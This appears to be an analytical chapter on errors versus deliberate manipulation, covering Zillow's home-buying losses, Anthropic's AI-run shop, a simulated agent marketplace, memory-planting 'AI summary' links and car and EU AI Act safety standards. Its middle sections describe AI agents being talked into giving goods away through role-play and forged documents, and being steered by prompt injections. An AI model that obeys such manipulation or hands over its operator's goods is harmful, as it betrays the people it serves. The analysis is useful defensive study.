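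Selection alone can't explain the swing in Zillow's margin, because owners also had information the model lacked in the spring, when Zillow was making money. But selection can increase the losses when a market turns. An owner who sees that houses on her street have stopped selling can accept an offer based on last month's rising prices, and the more out of date the forecast is, the more owners will do so. Zillow's purchases more than doubled in the quarter before it closed its home-buying business. If it overpaid by $29,000 per house, it would lose $116 million on 4,000 houses and $281 million on 9,680. Zillow also wanted to grow, so selection accounts for only some of the extra purchases.

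Opendoor's results in the same quarter don't rule out the market as the main cause of Zillow's losses. According to RISMedia's *Leading iBuyer Opendoor Shrugs Off Zillow Crash With Strong Q3* (2021), Opendoor bought 15,181 homes and made about 11% on each home it sold. But RISMedia compares that gain with the loss Zillow expected on homes it had not yet sold. Opendoor had presumably bought many of the homes it sold while prices were still rising, and it acknowledged that the market had inflated its result.

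By February 2022, Zillow was selling its remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected (Zillow, 2022). Its November forecast had therefore been too pessimistic, which fits Barton's complaint that the forecasts were wrong in both directions.

*Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a business-school teaching case, presents adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. The figures are consistent with both a market turn that made the forecasts wrong and owners who took advantage of the wrong forecasts, but neither the figures nor any of these accounts show how much each contributed to the loss.

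### An AI shopkeeper

A homeowner can only accept or reject Zillow's price, but a customer can argue with a language-model agent. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It lost the most by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

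Claudius also made mistakes without any pressure from customers. When one offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the discounts would count as a single problem under the cause test, because the same willingness would lead Claudius to undercharge both customers who asked innocently and customers who were testing it.

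For the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, the developers made several changes:

- They moved the shop to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5.
- They gave Claudius records of its customers, better web research tools and a display of what it had paid for each item.
- They made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product.
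- They added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive.

Claudius no longer lost money in most weeks. The required checks were among the most useful changes, although they raised prices and lengthened waits. Claudius became much better at ordinary business but remained easy to fool. It almost agreed to a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 American law. An employee also convinced it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it then announced that a human employee had won the job.

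Anthropic acknowledges that its staff, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the later improvement in profits partly reflects less pressure from them.

The chief executive agent added little protection. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic reports that they shared many blind spots. Shared blind spots can weaken any system in which one model checks another. Suppose one dishonest request in ten gets past the first model. If a checker with different weaknesses misses a tenth of those, one request in 100 gets through. If the checker has the same weaknesses, close to one in ten could still get through.

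### The shop in a newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* try both designs. The reporter Joanna Stern described the results in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version followed its rules while only a few people were in the chat. The *Journal* then opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius declared everything free for a day. Another cited a made-up company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and all prices fell to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

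The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive, refused price cuts for a while. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine produced forged company documents, including minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed and accepted the documents, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents may have lost track of their goals as the record of conversations grew. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to customers.

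The journalists had permission to do this, and the sums were small. In a real shop, forging the minutes would be fraud, but asking for a discount would be normal. The operator can't stop customers from haggling, but it can limit the discounts they get. A till that rejected any price below cost, whatever the agent had agreed to, would have blocked the free goods in both trials. Preventing the PlayStation purchase would have required a separate spending limit.

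### Sellers competing for an agent's business

Claudius was a seller facing human buyers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, reversed the roles and automated both sides. They built a simulated market in which buying agents search for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the sellers' agents, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's benefit from a purchase is

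U = V × F − P

where V is the value of meeting the customer's need, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Someone who values a meal at $20 and pays $12 gains $8, but loses $12 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she required.

The researchers then let a business manipulate its own description. It could claim false awards, invent satisfied customers, frighten buyers about competitors, or use a simple or a more forceful prompt injection. They measured success by how many payments the business received, out of a possible three.

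Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged fewer than one payment to the manipulating business, although Gemini's reported mean rose to 1.6 under the forceful injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulator. False awards and invented customers also worked on the two small models.

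Sonnet 4.5 accepted the forged board minutes a few weeks later. Both the tasks and the opponents were different. The businesses in the simulation used fixed descriptions and did not learn from failure, while the reporter kept trying new approaches.

The buying agents' largest weakness was a strong preference for the first proposal they received, which even an honest seller could exploit by replying first. Every model chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o chose the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

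A seller can profit from this by replying faster. Suppose it makes $20 on each job and 100 customers ask for proposals. At the rates at which GPT-4.1 picks first and third proposals, the seller earns $1,200 if it always replies first and $266 if it always replies third, so it could spend anything less than $934 on speed and still come out ahead. Customers gain nothing from that spending, and some will pay more because a better offer arrived too late.

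More choice also made the results worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A busy market might produce such long lists naturally, and a seller could produce them deliberately by registering under many names. Under the cause test, both cases are the same problem. A market could address the long lists by limiting each search to a few good matches, and the race to reply by holding all proposals until a deadline. But limiting the results depends on good search, and sellers would then compete to manipulate the search.

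### Recommendations planted in memory

Companies are already trying to influence real assistants. Many assistants store the user's preferences between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found web pages and emails with buttons that offer an AI summary. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The user may have forgotten the click by the time she asks for a recommendation weeks later.

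Microsoft counted 50 different examples in 60 days of email traffic, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons advertise the buttons as a way to get more citations from AI assistants.

These are counts of attempts; Microsoft did not measure how many recommendations changed. It reports that the method's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Still, the attempts show that ordinary companies will plant instructions when the tools are free and the risk of punishment seems low.

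### Whether a gate could notice

Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source". But companies can easily reword the request, and users also ask assistants to remember things. As with other planted instructions, the origin of the text is a better clue than its wording, so an assistant could ask the user before saving anything from a request that came through a link.

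There is no such clue with the houses. The purchases are out of distribution only as a group, because each house is ordinary and so is the error in its price. If the model is equally likely to overprice or underprice a house, the chance that 20 random houses are all overpriced is about one in a million. When owners choose which houses to sell, all 20 can be overpriced every time.

A gate that examines the details of each house can't detect this, because the group differs in value, which the company learns only when it resells the houses. Rejectron, the abstaining learner of Goldwasser and colleagues, doesn't help either, although it examines inputs in batches. Its guarantee requires that the inputs determine the right answer, but two houses with identical records can differ in value if, for example, one has a damp cellar.

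The company does see acceptances immediately. If it expects half of the owners to accept and 74% do, 200 offers produce 148 acceptances instead of about 100. Chance would almost never cause such a gap. At the rate Zillow was buying in its last full quarter, about 105 homes a day, 200 offers would take less than two days. The company could tell from the gap that its offers had become too generous, but not which ones. It would not detect selection that had been present from the start, because the expected rate would already include it. A company that wants to grow may also take a rise in acceptances as good news.

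Once the company notices, it can fall back fairly safely by lowering its offers or no longer making them, and the owners can sell to someone else. Closing an entire business is more expensive. Zillow expected closing its home-buying business to cost another $175 million to $230 million.

A buying agent's fallback is less safe when rivals can trigger it. An agent might reasonably avoid any restaurant accused of making customers ill, but a competing restaurant can exploit that caution by planting a false accusation. In the Magentic Marketplace experiments, the forceful injection included false claims that competitors had closed after an outbreak or were under investigation.

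## Safety standards and the EU AI Act: how rules divide the problem

A buying agent can become equally cautious after a real food scare or a rival's false accusation, but its developer may well assign the two problems to different people. Engineers and legislators often separate accidents from attacks in the same way. Car makers have separate standards for the two, and the EU's AI Act covers them in separate paragraphs.

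### Three standards for cars

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three standards that cover most of what can go wrong with a car's electronics:

- ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as designed.
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards in a car that has no such fault. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the car's software fails to recognise an uncommon road sign.
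- ISO/SAE 21434, published jointly with the engineering association SAE International, deals with cybersecurity.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is the most relevant to machine learning, because a trained model can misread a scene when nothing is broken. It calls a limit in the car's specification or performance a *functional insufficiency*, and the circumstance that exposes it a *triggering condition*. In one example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

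Engineers set a limit on the risk, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, and test whether the car stays within it. They also estimate the remaining risk from scenarios that nobody has identified. The standard covers remote assistance that can affect a car's decisions and lead to a safety hazard. Engineers could therefore use it to analyse problems like the queue for Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout.

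ISO 21448 also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. For example, a driver might turn on a highway feature in a city, where the car misses a stop sign, or fall asleep when they should be supervising the car. ISO's definition of misuse excludes deliberately altering the system and using it with intent to cause harm. The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats and *feature abuse*, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A draft listed by GlobalSpec gives the example of a substitute hand that fools the sensor that checks whether the driver is holding the wheel.

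The exclusion was narrower in the standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), where feature abuse meant intentionally altering how the system operates. The 2022 wording can also apply to someone who alters nothing. ISO began studying a working draft of the next edition in July 2026. The version of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* listed by Serbia's standards institute keeps the 2022 exclusions.

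ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a car's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces, according to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021). Engineers list ways to attack the car, then rate each by the damage it would do and how feasible it is. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, says the ratings for safety damage come from ISO 26262. Safety and security engineers can therefore agree on how bad an outcome would be while estimating its likelihood in different ways.

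### The same cone, dropped and placed

Suppose a traffic cone falls off a truck and lands in a lane just past a bend. A week later, someone puts an identical cone in the same place to disrupt driverless cars.

If the car has no fault, ISO 21448 covers the fallen cone, because the standard addresses hazards from a car's surroundings. The placed cone is harder to classify. The standard defines a triggering condition by what happens in the scene, without mentioning motive, so it could cover both cones. But it excludes deliberate abuse, and someone placed this cone deliberately. That exclusion may not apply, though, because it concerns actions that violate the system's intended use, and the person who placed the cone isn't using the car.

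ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't clearly cover the cone either. The person who placed it has not touched the car's electronics, and the car's camera may see the cone correctly. A security engineer could treat the camera as an interface under attack, but that is a stretch when the only input is an ordinary cone.

On the most natural reading, ISO 21448 covers how the car responds to a cone, whoever put it there. None of the three standards clearly makes anyone responsible for estimating how often people will put cones there on purpose, even though that frequency can determine whether the car meets its safety limit.

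For example, suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres a week and meets a fallen cone every 100,000 kilometres. One time in 50, a car brakes so hard that it endangers the driver behind. This happens about once every five weeks, or once in five million kilometres. If the limit is once in two million, the fleet passes. Then someone discovers that a cone placed just past a bend makes a car brake this hard every time, and uses the trick on five cars in one evening. That is as many dangerous stops as fallen cones cause in 25 weeks, and it puts the fleet at about ten times its limit for the week.

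Teaching the cars to brake more gently would help with both cones, so by the remedy test they are one problem. They are two problems by the measurement test, because the number of fallen cones doesn't predict what the saboteur will do.

Adversarial examples, such as a sticker that makes a car misread a sign, also fall under two standards. ISO assigns the weaknesses of AI algorithms to ISO 21448 and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. The same flaw in the model can therefore concern the teams applying each standard.

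### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest product requirements on *high-risk* systems, which include certain uses of AI in hiring, education and biometric identification. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the two paragraphs that divide the problem:

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
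|---|---|---|
| Source of trouble | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly from interaction with people or other systems | Unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities |
| Required resilience | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient" |
| Measures mentioned | Backup or fail-safe plans, and controls on feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Measures against poisoned training data or components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws |

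The Act uses "adversarial examples" in the broad sense that Gilmer and colleagues prefer, for any input designed to make a model err.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets paragraph 4 as covering non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 as covering adversarial robustness. The paper calls this split artificial because the EU's Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include unintended harmful events.

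They also point out that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but "resilient" to attacks. Read literally, the Act is stricter about attacks, although adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published defences they have targeted. But paragraph 5 also says that security measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and risks, so regulators need not demand a system that nobody can fool.

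The word "unauthorised" is harder to apply. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applications. An applicant who hides an instruction to the model in her CV has permission to apply but not to direct the ranking, so paragraph 5 probably covers her. Another applicant learns which phrases score well and uses them truthfully. He may rank higher than he deserves, but it is much less clear that he is unauthorised or has exploited a vulnerability.

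*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the required robustness as the ability to withstand deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to get round a system's safeguards. That is broader than the wording of paragraph 5, which doesn't mention users. Paragraph 4 could cover some of the remaining cases, because it includes errors arising from interaction with people and doesn't exclude deliberate behaviour. The Act's two paragraphs can therefore overlap, whereas the exclusions in ISO 21448 can leave a gap.

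Article 15 of the Act requires companies to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not its attack success rate. The article also requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include performance under attack but need not. A buyer who sees only the declared accuracy could therefore miss a difference like the one Lunghi and colleagues found between their two card-fraud models.

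### Dates, standards and exemptions

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from the original general date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay is that the *harmonised standards* are late. These are European technical standards that specify how to meet a legal requirement, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Nolte and colleagues describe robustness and cybersecurity as separate items in the standards programme, both due in April 2025. In July 2026 the EU cited delays to standards and alternative guidance as a reason for postponement. Until these are available, companies have to work out what evidence would satisfy each paragraph.

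Article 15 will also leave out many systems that people attack. It doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves their requirements to vehicle-approval law. The 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly, although the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as a bank's fraud filter.

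### NIST's categories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the boundary differently in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). A system is "safe" if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. This definition depends on the harm, so a crash can count as a safety failure whether or not it was deliberate.

A separate characteristic, "secure and resilient", covers both unexpected changes and attacks. Resilience includes withstanding unexpected events or changes in how people use a system. Security includes resilience as well as protection against attacks and recovery from them. Dragon fruit at the till and avocados in a green bag would both fall under this characteristic, although only the second concerns security.

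NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) covers only deliberate attacks. It classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning they target. One of these goals is to make a system unavailable, and the fallback test is meant to catch attacks of this kind.

### What separate analyses provide

The division lets each team use evidence that suits its problem. Safety engineers can estimate accident rates from traffic statistics and long test drives. An attack that nobody has tried has no past rate, but security engineers can still assess what it would require and how much damage it would do. According to its British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/SAE 21434:2021* (2021), the cybersecurity standard aims to help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods", which they can't do using past crash rates.

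Assessors of AI systems divide their work similarly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends testing reliability with extreme loads and unusual cases, monitoring for changes in the data, and testing how a system copes with disruption. For attacks, it recommends *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system fail. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also lists robustness tests and cybersecurity tests separately.

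Reliability and resistance to attack are different skills, and one combined score could hide a failure in either. A system that passes 98% of its reliability tests and none of its attack tests would average 49%, the same as one that passes about half of each, even though the first needs security work and the other needs work on both.

But separate teams can each assume that the other is handling a hazard. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for software that detects railway track. It separates robustness to malicious attacks from robustness to natural variations such as sensor noise. The paper considers how likely someone is to create adversarial examples, then sets out to argue in the safety case that robustness to them is not relevant to this use.

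That may be reasonable, since a vandal can block a railway line without knowing anything about machine learning. A team with expertise in safety, AI and railways must approve the argument, but the stated requirement doesn't mention security expertise. The argument also rules out only one kind of attack, not all deliberate interference. If vandals cover part of the track, the detector may face an unfamiliar scene that isn't on the list of natural variations.

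Fallbacks can be missed in the same way. ISO describes a *minimal risk condition* as a state that reduces risk when a car can't complete its trip, and a stationary car can qualify. So a safety team may count a stop as a success, while a security team that looks only for ways into the car's software may never consider that someone could want the car to stop. Article 15(4) creates a similar risk by suggesting fail-safe plans without addressing who could gain by triggering them.

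### Analysing safety and security together

One response is to keep the separate specialists but have them examine the same hazards together. PAS 11281, a British code of practice, asks car makers to consider how security affects safety throughout a vehicle's life. Guidance from the University of York sets out a seven-step risk assessment based on it and identifies four parts of a safety analysis that security concerns can change. Applied to the placed cone, they might work like this:

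- The boundary of the system might expand from the car to include its remote assistants and the street.
- The systems that affect safety might include the hotline that ambulance crews call to get a car moved.
- The people involved might include protesters and commercial rivals as well as passengers and other drivers.
- Engineers might have to drop the assumption that cones appear rarely and independently of one another.

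Another approach is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, which looks for unsafe actions instead of starting with broken parts. Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui (2018), whose work ISO lists in the bibliography of ISO 21448, proposed using it to integrate the safety and security analysis of autonomous vehicles. For a robotaxi, the analysis could go as follows:

1. Name a loss to prevent, such as a patient dying because an ambulance arrives late.
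2. Identify an action that could contribute, such as a car remaining stopped in the ambulance's path.
3. List the possible causes, including a broken sensor, a fallen cone, a slow remote answer and a saboteur's cone.
4. Look for a control that works for several of them, such as letting ambulance crews move the car themselves.

The team considers motive only at the third step, so it can't discard the hazard early on the grounds that it belongs to another department. The fourth step brings security back in, because if ambulance crews can move a car easily, a thief may be able to as well. The team therefore has to limit who can use the control. Working alone, a safety team might add the control without that limit, and a security team might block the control.

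This shows how separate analyses could miss a hazard, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers would need separate teams and a joint team to analyse the same vehicle in the same amount of time. They would then compare the hazards and remove duplicates and implausible ones, since a longer list is not necessarily better. Even then, the result would depend on the vehicle and the teams' experience.

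Analyzing safety and security together is also demanding. The York guidance says that developers of autonomous vehicles generally do not explicitly address how security affects safety, and it expects the British code to be challenging for industry. Part of the difficulty is keeping the analysis current. Engineers usually need to revise a safety argument about fallen cones only when the car or its surroundings change, but they would also have to revise it as soon as someone posted a video of a new way to stop the car.
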